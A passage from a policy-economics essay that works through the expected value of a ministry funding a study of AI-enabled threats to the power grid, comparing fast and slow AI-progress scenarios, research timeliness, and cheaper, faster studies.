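Excluding everyone with an interest would leave the ministry with assessors who know very little. It could instead have its own economists choose the inputs before they see the resulting estimate, and pay a sceptic to challenge the input that matters most. In the grid example, that input is the chance that officials will act on the study. At 5 per cent the study is worth £39 million, but at 0.1 per cent it is worth £780,000, less than the full cost of the submarine study. An applicant could honestly defend every figure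 about the threat and still overestimate the study's value by being too hopeful that officials will act.

### Research for a world where AI moves fast

Many disagreements about this funding are disagreements about how fast AI will advance. Platypus Economics describes the stakes as manageable if AI remains a useful but limited tool. Advocates of the research reply that they do not need to prove AI will advance quickly, because the research is most valuable if it does, and a ministry should give most weight to the cases in which its money would make a difference.

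In the grid example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI advances quickly, which makes the chance of an attack 10 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance that it advances slowly, which makes it 1 per cent. The study is worth £0.78 billion if AI advances quickly and nothing if it advances slowly. If the ministry will know which is happening when it decides about protection, the study is worth 20 per cent of £0.78 billion, or £156 million. So the advocates are right that a study can be worth buying even if it will probably turn out to be useless.

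If the ministry must decide about protection before it knows how fast AI is moving, it faces an average threat of 2.8 per cent, and the study is worth only £42 million. Most of the study's value comes from having it ready and waiting to see how fast AI moves before deciding. This approach suits a project whose main cost comes later, such as protecting the grid, better than one that has to start at once.

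The argument also has a weakness that its supporters seldom mention. When AI advances quickly, slow research is more likely to arrive too late or go out of date. AISI's estimate of how quickly cyber abilities were growing was out of date within months. If the grid study has only an even chance of arriving in time when AI advances quickly, its value falls from £156 million to £78 million, and a 5 per cent chance that officials act on it reduces that to £3.9 million. This is still four times the full cost of the submarine study. Other spending, including on plain defences such as spare transformers, may also be worth more when AI advances quickly, so research has to be better value than those alternatives too.

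A ministry that finds the argument convincing should therefore change which studies it funds. Suppose a smaller team could finish a rougher study in a few weeks, with a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real threat and a 25 per cent false-alarm rate. In the fast world, this study would be worth £0.47 billion, compared with £0.78 billion for the better study. But if the rougher study were always ready in time, its value today would be £94 million, compared with £78 million for the better study, which is ready in time only half the time.
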